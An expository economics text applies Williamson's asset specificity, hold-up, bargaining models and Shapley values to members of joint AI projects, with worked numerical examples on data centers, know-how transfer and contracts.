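# Relationship-Specific Investments in Joint AI Projects

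## What members contribute to a joint AI project, and what asset specificity means

In a joint AI project, several governments or companies pool resources to build AI systems under common rules. Each member contributes something, such as computer chips, buildings, people, data or practical skill. Some of these contributions keep most of their value if the member later leaves. Others lose much of it, which weakens the member's bargaining position once it has made them. Economists call contributions that lose value in this way relationship-specific investments, and use the term asset specificity for the property that makes them risky. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, did most to develop the idea, mainly to explain why firms make some parts themselves and buy others.

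Suppose a country agrees to build a data center for a joint AI project at a cost of $10 billion. In return it gets a share of the revenue and the use of the models, which it values together at $12 billion. Once the data center is running, the other members ask to reopen the terms because their own costs have risen and they now think the country's share is too generous. The country could refuse and leave, but the best outside offer for the site is $3 billion, because it is remote and its cooling and cabling suit the project's machines. Before construction the country would have rejected any package worth less than $10 billion, but now it would be better off accepting one worth $4 billion than leaving.

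The country's sunk cost, the part of its outlay that it cannot recover, is $7 billion. The data center's salvage value, its worth to the country outside the project, is $3 billion. Asset specificity is the value an investment loses when it moves to its best use outside the relationship. Here it is $9 billion, the difference between the data center's $12 billion value within the project and its salvage value. The other members can try to take part of that $9 billion. Economists call this a hold-up, in which one side uses a partner's sunk investment to extract better terms than the two first agreed. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, notes that theoretical models often assume the party making the threat gets half. He also points out that a party that expects a hold-up has less reason to invest in the first place.

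### What members bring

Building a large AI model takes five kinds of input, and a member may supply any of them.

- Chips do the arithmetic. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that the finished model consists of, and specialized processors make these adjustments at great speed.
- Data centers house the chips and give them power, cooling and fast connections, so that thousands of chips can work on one model at once.
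- Researchers choose what to train and how, run the experiments, and work out why a training run has failed.
- Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, code, images, and examples of people correcting a model's answers.
- Know-how is practical knowledge of how to build AI systems. Much of it is unwritten, and people carry it with them.

### Why the agreement does not protect the country

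The country in the example had an agreement, and a perfect one would have been enough to protect it. Tadelis and Williamson (2012) explain in *Transaction Cost Economics* that specific assets do no harm by themselves, because a long-term contract could in principle specify what happens in every future case. Problems arise when the contract has gaps, an event falls into one, a partner facing high stakes follows the letter of the deal rather than its spirit, and courts cannot fill the gap quickly or knowledgeably.

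Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, which leaves matters for the parties to bargain over later. Williamson held that all complex contracts are incomplete, because people mean to act rationally but can foresee only so much. The problem seems especially bad in an AI project, because members who sign in the first year do not know how many chips the project will need in the third year or what the models will be able to do by then. Agreements between governments are also harder to enforce, since an international court can generally hear a dispute between states only with their consent.

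The standard industrial example is Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its plants in 1919 to make more car bodies for General Motors. As Benjamin Klein tells it, both companies foresaw that one could exploit the other. General Motors could have threatened to stop buying once the plants were built, so before Fisher expanded, General Motors promised to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. That promise would have let Fisher raise its prices, so the contract set them at cost plus an amount that gave Fisher a normal return on its capital.

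In 1922 General Motors asked Fisher to build new body plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, which the contract did not cover. Fisher resisted, and agreed only after General Motors offered to pay half of the extra investment. The pricing formula stayed the same although Fisher now had less capital at stake, so Fisher's profits rose at General Motors' expense. General Motors could not go elsewhere, because the clause that protected Fisher's investment required it to buy from Fisher. The dispute ended in 1926, when General Motors bought the 40 percent of Fisher that it did not already own.

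Ronald Coase doubted that hold-ups matter much. He argued that concern for future business usually restrains the parties, and he pointed out that every body plant Fisher built from 1922 to 1924 was next to an assembly plant. Klein accepts that fact but interprets Fisher's refusal as a threat, and the hold-up as the better terms Fisher got for dropping it. On this reading, a hold-up can shift a lot of money with little visible damage, which makes it hard to detect in the records of any joint venture.

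Klein also disagrees with Williamson, who described opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein thinks a hold-up requires no deception, only an event that the contract did not cover and a reputation too weak to restrain the party that gains from the event. This seems to describe a quarrel among governments better, since each side can sincerely believe that circumstances have changed.

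### Williamson's kinds of specificity

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, defines asset specificity in terms of durable investments that a party makes to support a particular transaction and that would be worth much less in other uses or to other users if the transaction ended early. He lists four kinds: site, physical asset, human asset and dedicated capacity. His later lists add brand names and temporal specificity, in which value depends on timing.

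| Kind | What ties the asset down | Industrial example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Its location | A coal-burning power plant beside a coal mine | A data center next to the project's main one, so that both can share a training run |
| Physical | Its design | Tools and dies that shape one carmaker's bodies | A chip that a member designs around the project's own models |
| Human | Skills from working together | A head clerk who knows one firm's people and affairs | Engineers who have spent two years on the project's private training code |
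| Dedicated capacity | Its amount, even if the equipment is ordinary | Fisher Body's expansion for General Motors | A standard data center far larger than its owner could fill alone |
| Temporal | The moment of delivery | A late fuselage section that stops an aircraft's assembly | Computing power that the project needs in the middle of a training run |

The clerk example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, whom Williamson quotes. Marshall supposed that losing the clerk might cost the firm several times his salary, while the clerk could probably not earn half that salary elsewhere. Both sides would lose if they parted, as in the engineers' case.

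Klein reports that the tools and dies were highly specific to General Motors, which bought and owned them, so Fisher ran no risk on them. A joint project could protect its members in the same way by buying unusual chips itself, but it cannot buy its engineers, and nobody can move a site.

The aircraft example is based on Boeing's 787. Tadelis and Williamson say that problems at outside suppliers seriously delayed the aircraft in late 2007, and that things improved after Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009. They present this as a failure of coordination and don't accuse any supplier of exploiting the delay, but it shows how much a supplier could demand if it chose to.

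The size of an investment is a poor guide to its specificity. Williamson thinks the useful question is whether the owner can redeploy the asset, not whether accountants class its cost as fixed or variable. A general-purpose building or an airplane is a fixed cost, but its owner can use it for other work. Training staff in one firm's methods counts as a variable cost, but much of that money can't be recovered. By the same reasoning, a member might spend billions on standard chips and remain fairly free to leave a project, while another that spends far less on teaching its engineers a partner's system finds it hard to leave.

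The parties also partly choose how specific an investment is. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, observes that they can redesign a product to make it less specific, with some loss of performance. The country in the example could have built for standard machines on a site with other potential customers, and accepted a slower or more expensive data center.

### The fundamental transformation

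Before it commits, a country with money and cheap electricity may have several AI projects to choose from, and each project may have several possible hosts. Competition protects both sides, since a party that asks too much loses the deal. If the country then builds a data center specific to one project, it can no longer take the data center to a rival project without a heavy loss, and rival hosts can no longer compete on equal terms when the contract comes up for renewal. Williamson calls this shift from many possible partners to a single one the "fundamental transformation."

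The winner of a contract has an advantage at renewal only if there has been an investment specific to the relationship. Otherwise, it must match other bids to keep the work. These investments need not be large or deliberate. Tadelis and Williamson point to knowledge and skills that the parties pick up incidentally while working together, so members of a project that begins with standard equipment can still find it hard to separate later.

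The country and the project often depend on each other. A project whose largest chip cluster is on the country's soil would lose months if the country left, which gives the country bargaining power. The country would accept no less than its $3 billion salvage value, and the other members would pay no more to keep the site than it would cost the project to replace it. Williamson expects the two sides to haggle over every change that brings a gain, and expects some useful changes never to be proposed because neither side wants to start the argument. He allows that trust between individual negotiators can reduce these problems, and cites studies of freight contracts in which it did.

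An investor is not simply a victim if it can charge for the hazard in advance. In *Transaction cost economics*, an overview for students, Williamson argues that farsighted suppliers foresee the hazard and ask a higher price when they lack safeguards, which gives the buyer its own reason to offer protection. By this argument, a country that must build first would demand a larger share at the outset. The argument is sound if the country can estimate the risk fairly well and find partners who can pay for it in advance, but both are doubtful when the final product is an AI system whose value nobody knows yet.

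### Partner-specific and use-specific assets

Williamson's definition mentions both other uses and other users, but only the users matter for a hold-up. Peter Klein (2007), in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, gives the example of a machine that can make only one kind of screw. The machine is highly use-specific, but if many customers want that screw, the machine's value does not depend on any one of them. An asset ties its owner to one relationship only when it is partner-specific, meaning that it is worth less with any other partner. Klein adds that the partner may be a supplier or a customer.

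A cluster of AI chips may be like the screw machine if it is useless for anything except AI but any AI developer would want it. A slump in demand for AI would hurt its owner, but no single partner could threaten to cause one.

Suppose a second AI developer would take the hypothetical data center for $8 billion, while its best use outside AI is still worth $3 billion. The quasi-rent, the return on an asset already in place above the minimum needed to keep it in its present use, is $9 billion. In a 1978 paper that Williamson cites, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian single out the part of a quasi-rent that a partner can seize, which is the excess over the asset's value to the user who values it next most. Here that part is $4 billion. The second developer's interest raises the country's salvage value from $3 billion to $8 billion and lowers its sunk cost to $2 billion, without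 any change to the building.

If security rules or export controls stop the country from dealing with the second developer, the data center is partner-specific in practice, even if its equipment is standard.

### What members bargain over

Members bargain over who pays the next round of costs and how to divide any revenue. They also bargain over access. A member may have the right only to use the models through the project's servers, or it may hold a copy of the weights, so that it can run the models itself. Members also bargain over votes on what to build and when to release it.

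The last subject is the alignment target, the values or instructions that an AI system is trained to follow. It is harder to write into a founding agreement than a revenue share, because much of it concerns how a model should behave in situations nobody has yet imagined. Members will therefore settle a good part of it later, after some of them have made contributions they can't recover. A member with a poor outside option, meaning it would do badly if bargaining failed and it went its own way, may keep all the money it was promised but concede on the alignment target.

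### The same idea in recent work on AI platforms

Several papers from 2026 apply Williamson's reasoning to companies that build products on another company's AI platform. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, consider firms that sell specialized AI for fields such as law or accounting through a general-purpose AI agent. Such a firm may adapt its software to one agent's way of calling tools, and the agent's owner can then send customers to a competitor. The firm can lose traffic this way even if the revenue split in its contract stays the same. In a companion paper, *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), they describe the returns on such investments as quasi-rents that the platform can capture. They advise firms to negotiate protections such as notice of changes and rights on termination, but to rely more on assets that keep their value with any platform, such as audit trails and customer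 trust.

Xie (2026) models the problem mathematically in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*. The platform first decides how much of their record, including task history and reputation, developers may take elsewhere. Developers then invest, after which the platform resets its fees, leaving each developer only what it could earn outside. If that outside return is *r* per unit of investment and investing an amount *e* costs *ce*²/2, each developer chooses *e* = *r*/*c*. This is too little whenever another unit of investment would add more than *r* to the platform's total value. A right to take the record elsewhere raises *r* and therefore investment.

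Granting the right can also benefit the platform, if the extra investment is worth more to it than the larger share it leaves to developers and the business it loses to rivals. With Xie's hypothetical numbers, the platform earns the most when it grants 42 percent of the fullest possible right, and investment is then about twice what it would be without the right. The right protects developers only if another platform will recognize the record. In a joint AI project, the nearest equivalent would be a member's right to leave with a copy of the weights.

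Two other papers predict that AI will loosen some of these ties. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of writing software to fit one firm's needs, so firms can more often build it themselves and avoid depending on a vendor. In *The Headless Firm* (2026), Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company in this business, predict that AI agents will make it cheaper to coordinate across company boundaries and so favor smaller, specialized firms. They accept Williamson's point that highly specific investments still push firms to integrate, and they expect their prediction to hold less well in industries that need a lot of capital, which include chips and data centers.

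## Theory: how a sunk contribution changes a member's share

A partner can take only part of what a member has invested, because at some point the member will do better by leaving. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use the example of a printing press to show where that point lies in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

### The printing press

A publisher pays the owner of a press $5,500 a day for printing. Buying and installing the press cost the owner the equivalent of $4,000 a day, and running it costs another $1,500, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press to another site, it would earn $1,000 a day there. A second publisher, who could use the press where it stands, would pay at most $3,500 a day.

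Once the press is in place, the owner can't get the $4,000 back by stopping work. The first publisher pays $5,500. Subtracting $1,500 in running costs and the $1,000 that the press could earn elsewhere leaves a quasi-rent of $3,000. If nobody else wanted printing at that site, the publisher could cut the price by nearly $3,000, to just over $2,500, and the owner would still do better by staying than by moving the press.

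If the price falls below $3,500, the owner can switch to the second publisher without moving the press, so the first publisher can take at most $2,000 a day of the quasi-rent. It can't take the other $1,000, which comes from having the press at a site where two publishers want it.

In the terms used for AI projects, the owner's salvage value is $2,000 a day, the second publisher's $3,500 minus running costs. That is more than the owner would get by moving the press, but it covers only half of the press's $4,000 daily cost.

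Two details in the paper do not fit its figures. Klein and colleagues switch from a daily to a weekly rent partway through. They also write that the press would keep running even if its owner got as little as $1,500, which ignores the $1,000 the owner could get by moving it. The paper's figures of $3,000 and $2,000 are correct.

This is an example of Williamson's fundamental transformation, and the publisher can benefit from it without having a monopoly. The press owner has some power too. A newspaper that can't print tonight loses tonight's sales, so the owner could claim a breakdown or unusual repair costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't. Book publishers plan well ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country.

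### Splitting the surplus

The press example shows the most that a partner could take. To predict what it will take, economists usually use a rule for dividing gains that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side gets what it would have if the talks failed, plus a share of what the two gain by agreeing.

Suppose a member spends an amount *I* on a joint AI project. The project then produces a joint return *V*. The other members, who bargain as a bloc, would get *R* without this member, and the member would get its salvage value *S* without them. Staying together is therefore worth *V* − *S* − *R* more than parting. If the member's bargaining share is *b*, a fraction between 0 and 1, it ends up with

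*S* + *b*(*V* − *S* − *R*).

The amount *I* does not appear, because the member has spent it whether the talks succeed or fail. If the member settles the terms before it spends anything, it still has *I* to fall back on, and *I* takes the place of *S*. It then ends up with

*I* + *b*(*V* − *I* − *R*).

The difference between the two results is (1 − *b*)(*I* − *S*), where *I* − *S* is the sunk cost and 1 − *b* is the others' bargaining share. Bargaining late therefore costs the member the others' share of its sunk cost. Once the member has invested, it loses *I* − *S* if there is no deal. Avoiding that loss counts as part of the gain from agreeing, and the others get their share of that gain.

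Suppose *I* = 100, *V* = 180 and *R* = 20, in billions of dollars, and *b* = 1/2. If the members agree on terms before one of them invests, that member receives 100 + ½(60) = 130, a profit of 30. If they bargain after it has invested and the investment's salvage value is 40, it receives 40 + ½(120) = 100 and breaks even. If the salvage value is 20, it receives 20 + ½(140) = 90 and loses 10. The project's total surplus, measured before the investment, is 60 in all three cases.

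Caballero and Hammour (1998), in *The Macroeconomics of Specificity*, measure specificity as the share of an input that its owner can no longer use once the relationship ends. If the rest keeps its full value, a contribution of 100 with a salvage value of 40 is 60 percent specific, and one with a salvage value of 20 is 80 percent specific. A member's estimated loss from bargaining after contributing is the outlay times the specific share times the other members' bargaining share.

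The member's share also depends on the others' fallback, *R*. If they had nothing without the member, so that *R* = 0, a member with a salvage value of 20 would receive 100 instead of 90. If they could replace most of what it brings and *R* were 60, it would receive only 70. A member is therefore safer when the project depends on it, so contributing something the others can copy weakens its position.

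The formula treats *V* as money that the members can divide in any proportion. If the agreement fixes the revenue shares, the other members may instead take their gain as votes or control of the alignment target.

### Why members invest too little

A member that expects to receive 90 for spending 100 will refuse to invest. This leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. The project would have produced 180 at a cost of 100, a net gain of 80, and the others can get only 20 by themselves, so refusing wastes a joint gain of 60. The others lose the most, because they would have kept 90 and now have 20.

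The others therefore have a good reason to protect the member. If they paid 10 of the 100 as construction went along, the member would break even and they would still finish with 80. This works if they can see what they are paying for. They can inspect a data center, but they will find it harder to tell whether a member has sent its best engineers. The payment also has to arrive while the member is spending, because the others can reopen a promise to pay later.

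When a member can choose how much to contribute, as it often can, it invests less than it should. Suppose an extra dollar adds *v* to the joint return and *s* to the member's salvage value. The member receives *s* + *b*(*v* − *s*). It should keep spending until *v* falls to $1, but it will stop when the amount it receives falls to $1. With equal bargaining power (*b* = ½), it stops when *v* is still $1.60 if 40 cents of each dollar is recoverable, and $1.80 if only 20 cents is.

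The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the joint return is 20 times the square root of the amount spent, the best outlay is 100, for a return of 200 and a net gain of 100. A member that can recover 40 percent of its outlay spends 39, and the net gain is 86. If it can recover 20 percent, it spends 31, and the net gain is 80. The outlay falls by more than half while the net gain falls by a fifth or less, because the member drops the least productive spending first. If a project needs some minimum outlay to work, as a large training run does, the loss could be much greater.

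Xie's model of AI platforms is the extreme case, with *b* = 0. In an extension, Xie gives developers a bargaining share, and the hold-up problem remains as long as the platform keeps some bargaining power. Xie identifies a second cause of underinvestment. One developer's payment agent may let other developers' agents complete a purchase that they could previously only recommend. The first developer does not collect that value, so it would invest too little even if the return on its own product were completely safe. The same problem is likely in a joint AI project, where better data from one member makes another member's chips more productive.

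Caballero and Hammour trace the idea, which predates the formulas, to Henry Simons, who argued in 1944 that investors would hold back if they expected organized labor to take the earnings on plants they had already built. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with AI agents as the bargainers. They found that sellers without a contract never invested, though people in a similar experiment often did.

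Members can also waste money trying to improve their bargaining positions. Klein and colleagues expect a publisher to pay for standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having, and investors to choose less specific assets to avoid being "locked in." In the example, a member with equal bargaining power gains 10 by raising its salvage value from 20 to 40. It would therefore pay up to 10 for changes to its data center that do nothing for the project. The others might likewise build a duplicate cluster to raise *R*.

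### When leaving is an empty threat

The formula's assumption that a better fallback always brings a better deal is doubtful. Suppose the member with a salvage value of 40 demands 100 and threatens to leave, and the others offer 90. The others know the member won't leave, because it would then get only 40, so the threat should not change their offer.

The outside-option principle comes from models in which two sides take turns making offers and lose something with each round of delay. If the sides are equally impatient and can make offers in quick succession, they settle at once on an equal split. If one side can leave for an option worth less than its half, that option has no effect on the split. If the option is worth more than half, that side receives exactly what the option is worth, and the other side keeps the rest.

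In the example, an equal split of 180 gives the member 90, whether its salvage value is 40 or 20. The salvage value would raise that amount only if it were above 90. The table compares the two rules for a member that bargains after spending 100.

| Salvage value | Payoff if the sides split the surplus | Payoff under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 |
| 40 | 100 | 90 |
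| 80 | 120 | 90 |
| 95 | 127.5 | 95 |

At a salvage value of 20, the rules give the same result only because the others' fallback is also 20. Below 20, the member does better under the outside-option principle, because the others can't take advantage of its low salvage value by pointing to an exit that neither side wants. Above 20, the member loses most of the benefit of having kept its options open under that principle. A member that chose standard equipment to protect itself, and can recover 80, still loses 10.

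The unspent 100, however, counts in full before the member commits, because the member can use that money while the talks continue. Fixing the terms first still brings the member 130, provided the others can also earn their 20 during the talks. Bargaining late then costs the member 40 at any salvage value up to 90.

Under the outside-option principle, a member's patience affects its share more than its option to leave does. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989) shows that each side's share depends on how heavily both sides discount later gains. If the member's discount rate is 10 percent a year and the others' is 5 percent, the member gets a third of the return, or 60 of the 180. A government that needs a result before an election could therefore get a small share even if its data center had other customers.

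The principle has some experimental support. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), it predicted people's deals better than the usual practice of treating outside options as the starting point.

### Which rule applies

The effect of a member's fallback depends on whether the member can use it while negotiating. *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?* (de Meza and Lockwood 1998) finds that the standard results hold if managers can do other work while they negotiate, but that the results are very different if taking another job ends the negotiation. A country that can rent its data center to outside customers by the week during a dispute loses less by waiting, so the surplus formula applies. If the country would instead have to end the negotiation and sign a ten-year lease with a new customer, the lease affects its share only if it is worth more than the deal on offer.

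The formula also applies when talks may collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as a change of government or a new export ban. The fallback is then an outcome the member may actually face, not merely a threat. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) distinguish this fear of breakdown from impatience as reasons to settle.

Most disputes probably involve some of each. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein combine them by starting each side from its fallback multiplied by *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), where *λ* is the rate at which outside events end talks and *ρ* is the side's discount rate. If both rates are 10 percent a year, each side starts from half its fallback. The member with a salvage value of 40 starts from 20 and the others start from 10. The two sides split the remaining 150 equally, so the member gets 95, midway between the shares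 the two rules give.

The choice of rule can reverse advice about who should own what. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) gives the example of a skipper and a chef who run a luxury cruise. The skipper can research a better route at a cost of 11, which raises the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100.

Suppose first that they split the surplus. If the skipper owns the yacht, he could earn 60 alone with the research and 50 without it, and the chef could earn 20 alone. The research raises his share by 15, from 55 to 70, so he does it. If the chef owns the yacht, she could earn 50 alone and he could earn 20. The research then raises his share by only 10, from 25 to 35, so he doesn't do it.

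Under the outside-option principle, the skipper does the research only if the chef owns the yacht. She then gets 50 whether or not he does it, and he keeps the rest, which the research raises from 30 to 50. If the skipper owns the yacht, he receives only what he could earn alone. The research raises that by 10, which is less than it costs.

So a member whose exit is good enough to set its pay has little reason to invest in anything that does not improve that exit. Some of the skipper's work may stay with the yacht. If he also pays 5 to modify the keel, and this adds 10 to what the yacht's owner could earn alone, the work strengthens the position of a chef who owns the yacht. The skipper will then do the work only if he owns the yacht himself.

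Neither rule is certain to hold if the details of the bargaining change. Binmore and colleagues report that a final offer may be believable after all if a side can walk out just after the other refuses its offer, for example by hanging up the telephone. They also describe a three-player game in which any division can be a stable outcome if the players are patient enough. This limits the use of the formulas in projects with many members. They hold if the other members act as one, but they don't predict what will happen if some of the others take a member's side.

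### What keeps partners honest

Both rules assume that the others will reopen the terms whenever they would gain from it. Yet companies often make specific investments, and most don't suffer for it. Benjamin Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, attributes this to the courts and private sanctions working together. A partner that breaks its word loses future business with the victim and some of its reputation with everyone else, so it keeps its word as long as these losses exceed what it would gain. Klein calls the conditions under which this holds the self-enforcing range, and argues that hold-ups occur when the market changes enough to push a relationship outside it.

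Suppose the other members agreed to pay the contributing member 130, the contribution has a salvage value of 20, and breaking the agreement would cost either side 50 in lost trust. If the joint return is 180, renegotiation would cut the payment to 90. The others would gain 40 and lose 50, so they pay what they promised. If the return falls to 140, renegotiation would cut the payment to 70. The others would gain 60 and still lose only 50, so they reopen the deal.

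An unexpectedly high return can also break the agreement. If the return rises to 400, the member could get 200 by threatening to pull out, 70 more than it was promised. With these figures, the agreement holds for returns between 160 and 360.

Contract terms can change the range of returns over which the agreement holds. Suppose the others had promised the member 72 percent of the return, which also comes to about 130 at a return of 180. The agreement then survives a fall to 140, because the others would gain only about 31 by renegotiating. But at a return of 400 they would gain nearly 90 by cutting the member back to half, and the agreement now fails at any return above about 225. A percentage is therefore safer than a fixed payment when the return falls, but riskier when it rises. In an AI project whose value might multiply within a few years, the others may be most tempted to break a promise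 of a generous percentage.

A contract can also raise the cost of breaking it. Klein and colleagues mention bonds, which a party forfeits if it misbehaves. If the others had posted a bond of 15, the fixed payment would still hold if the return fell to 130.

Shares in a partner's company may give less protection than they seem to. In his later account of General Motors and Fisher Body, Klein notes that General Motors already owned 60 percent of Fisher when Fisher won better terms in 1922. For the first five years those shares were in a trust over which Fisher had a veto, and afterwards General Motors could not legally use its votes to override the minority owners. A second dispute in 1925 and 1926, over a new plant in Flint, Michigan, did more visible harm because Fisher went on supplying Buick bodies from Detroit, which was less efficient.

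Klein's argument implies that a member is less likely to refuse to invest than the simple arithmetic suggests. A member that expects 130 if the others keep their word and 90 if they don't will still spend 100, unless it thinks the chance of a hold-up is more than three in four. If hold-ups come mainly in slumps and leave it with 70, that threshold falls to one in two. A member might put the risk that high if it thinks the partners will do no more projects together. This could happen in AI if governments come to believe that the first sufficiently powerful model will settle who leads. They would then have little future cooperation to lose, so the range of conditions in which they keep their word would shrink just as the stakes grew.

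## Theory: contributions that can be copied, renewed or replaced

A data center stays in place, so partners who fall out with its owner lose the use of it. But if a member teaches the others how to clean training data or diagnose a failing run, they keep that knowledge after the member leaves. The surplus formula, *S* + *b*(*V* − *S* − *R*), covers both cases if the two fallbacks, *S* and *R*, depend on what the member contributes.

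*S* and *R* can change in three ways. Stranding lowers *S* because the member has turned money or staff time into something worth less elsewhere. Transfer raises *R* because the others keep what the member taught them or let them copy. Continuing dependence lowers *R* because the others' work would stall without fresh supplies from the member, such as new chips or current data.

The table takes the member from the running example, which spent 100 on a project that returns 180 and has half the bargaining power.

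| What has happened | *S* | *R* | Member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Stranding: the member's site loses other possible customers | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Transfer: the others have learned the member's know-how | 40 | 70 | 75 |
| Continuing dependence: the others can do nothing without fresh supplies | 40 | 0 | 110 |
| Stranding and transfer together | 20 | 70 | 65 |

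Transfer hurts the member most here, even though the member still knows everything it knew before and its fallback is still 40. Teaching may also make the project more productive, but the member doesn't benefit if the others could keep the improvement without it. If the lesson adds 50 to both *V* and *R*, the member's payoff stays at 100 and the others get the whole gain.

Bargaining power affects which danger is greater. Each dollar of stranding costs the member 1 − *b*, the others' bargaining share, and each dollar of transfer costs it *b*, its own share. For a strong bargainer with *b* = 0.8, the stranding in the table costs 4 and the transfer costs 40. For a weak bargainer with *b* = 0.2, the stranding costs 16 and the transfer costs 10.

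The others' fallback of 70 probably counts in full, because they can keep using a technique they have learned while the dispute lasts. If they had to end the talks to use their fallback, the outside-option principle would protect the member, since 70 is less than the 90 they get from an equal split.

Know-how also goes out of date. If, without new lessons, half of what the others learned became useless, *R* would fall from 70 to 45 and the member's payoff would recover to 87.5. A member that keeps producing new techniques is therefore much safer than one with a single good technique to teach.

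### Selling know-how before teaching it

It is hard for a member to settle the price of its know-how before sharing it. Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer can't know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has acquired it for nothing.

The paradox would disappear if the seller kept enforceable rights over the use of the information, but Arrow thought the law could offer only partial protection. Using information productively tends to reveal it, employees carry it from one firm to another, and a piece of information is hard to define precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Arrow suggested that a buyer might instead judge information by the average value of its kind. If buyers do this, a member with unusually good know-how would do best to withhold it.

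*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of the problem. Suppose a member's know-how is worth 100 if shared with a partner and 40 if used alone. The partner can take whatever the member reveals without paying, so the member reveals nothing and earns 40, and the other 60 is lost. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many relationships with investors never form because a founder may fear that disclosing an invention will lead to imitation.

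Their remedy relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Each side sends an AI agent into the sealed area, where the seller's agent reveals the know-how and the buyer's agent evaluates it. If the agents agree on a price, the program releases the know-how and the payment together, and otherwise it deletes everything. With equal bargaining power, the seller gets 70, which is its fallback of 40 plus half of the 60 surplus from the deal.

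The secret is safe only if the hardware providers would lose more by stealing it than they would gain. Suppose a theft needs three providers to collude, investigators have a 50% chance of catching each one, and catching one exposes all three. Under the paper's limit, secrets worth up to 21 times the penalty on each provider are safe. The paper also prints an inequality in which the thieves are penalized only if investigators catch all of them, which would cut the limit to less than half the penalty on each provider. The know-how behind a leading AI model might be worth many billions, so the penalties would have to be very large.

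The method suits a finished item that a program can test, such as training code. It does much less for engineers who teach a partner's staff over several years, because people cannot verifiably forget, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall*. They also note that attackers have extracted secrets from sealed hardware by watching its timing and memory use. Once a deal goes through, the buyer has the know-how for good, so the seller needs to get the full price at that moment.

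### When the benefit goes to the partner

Contracts can protect some investments quite well. Suppose a member will supply a dataset that costs it $30 million to deliver and is worth $60 million to the others. With equal bargaining power, they agree on a price of $45 million. The member can also make either of two worthwhile improvements, each costing $10 million. New software would cut its delivery cost by $15 million, and expert checks would make the dataset worth $15 million more to the others. If they set the price only after the work is finished, the member gets half of either gain, $7.5 million. That is less than the improvement costs, so the member makes neither.

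If they fix the price at $45 million beforehand, the member buys the software because it keeps the whole saving. The member still doesn't pay for the checks, which benefit only the others.

A cleverer contract might let the others buy the dataset for $70 million or refuse it. They would buy it with the checks, when it is worth $75 million, but not without them, when it is worth only $60 million. This works only if a refusal is final. Otherwise the others will refuse even a checked dataset and reopen the talks, expecting to settle at $52.5 million. The checks then raise the price by $7.5 million, the same as with no contract.

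Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call investments like the expert checks "cooperative." According to Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, they find that contracts have no value if an investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. Vercammen finds that contracts regain value under a different assumption about what the two sides know. Hausch and Che's result is still worrying for AI projects, since much of what members contribute, such as training staff or sharing research, mainly makes the others more productive. Governments would also find it hard to make a believable promise never to renegotiate.

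The damages a court awards for breach also affect whether members invest. The usual remedy, expectation damages, gives the victim the profit it would have made. If the others rejected the dataset under the $45 million contract, they would owe the member its $15 million profit whether or not it had paid for checks, so the remedy gives it no reason to do them. Che and Chung (1999), in *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, find that reliance damages, which repay what the victim spent, work best for investments like these checks and can produce the efficient amount if the parties can renegotiate afterwards. Damages that the parties fix in advance do better than expectation damages but still fall short. For a joint AI project, this suggests a clause that repays a departing member's documented spending on teaching and data, although somebody would have to audit the spending.

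### More than two members

So far the other members have bargained as a bloc. When members bargain separately, economists often use the Shapley value. If the members join the project one at a time, each adds some amount to what those already there could produce. A member's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. With two equally strong sides, it gives the same answer as the surplus formula.

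Suppose a project needs a chip supplier, a data center host and a developer. Together they produce 90, and no smaller group can produce anything, so whoever joins last adds the whole 90. Each member is last in a third of the possible joining orders, so each adds 30 on average and receives that amount.

Now suppose a second, equally good host joins. A host adds 90 only if it joins after the supplier and the developer and before the other host. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each host gets 7.5. The supplier and the developer get 37.5 each. Together the two hosts get 15, half of what the single host received. With three hosts, each would get 3.

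These figures assume that the parties bargain and nobody holds an auction. If the hosts bid against each other, each would undercut the other until neither earned more than its fallback, which is zero here. The hosts would do better negotiating as a single bloc, which would again get 30, or 15 each. But a bloc can also hurt its members. If there is one host and the supplier and developer form a bloc against it, the host gets 45 instead of 30, because it is now one of two essential parties rather than three.

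The same method shows how transferring knowledge affects each party's share. Suppose the developer teaches the supplier and the single host enough to produce 60 without the developer. Those two now split the 60 equally, and all three split the remaining 30 equally. The developer's share falls from 30 to 10, while the other two get 40 each.

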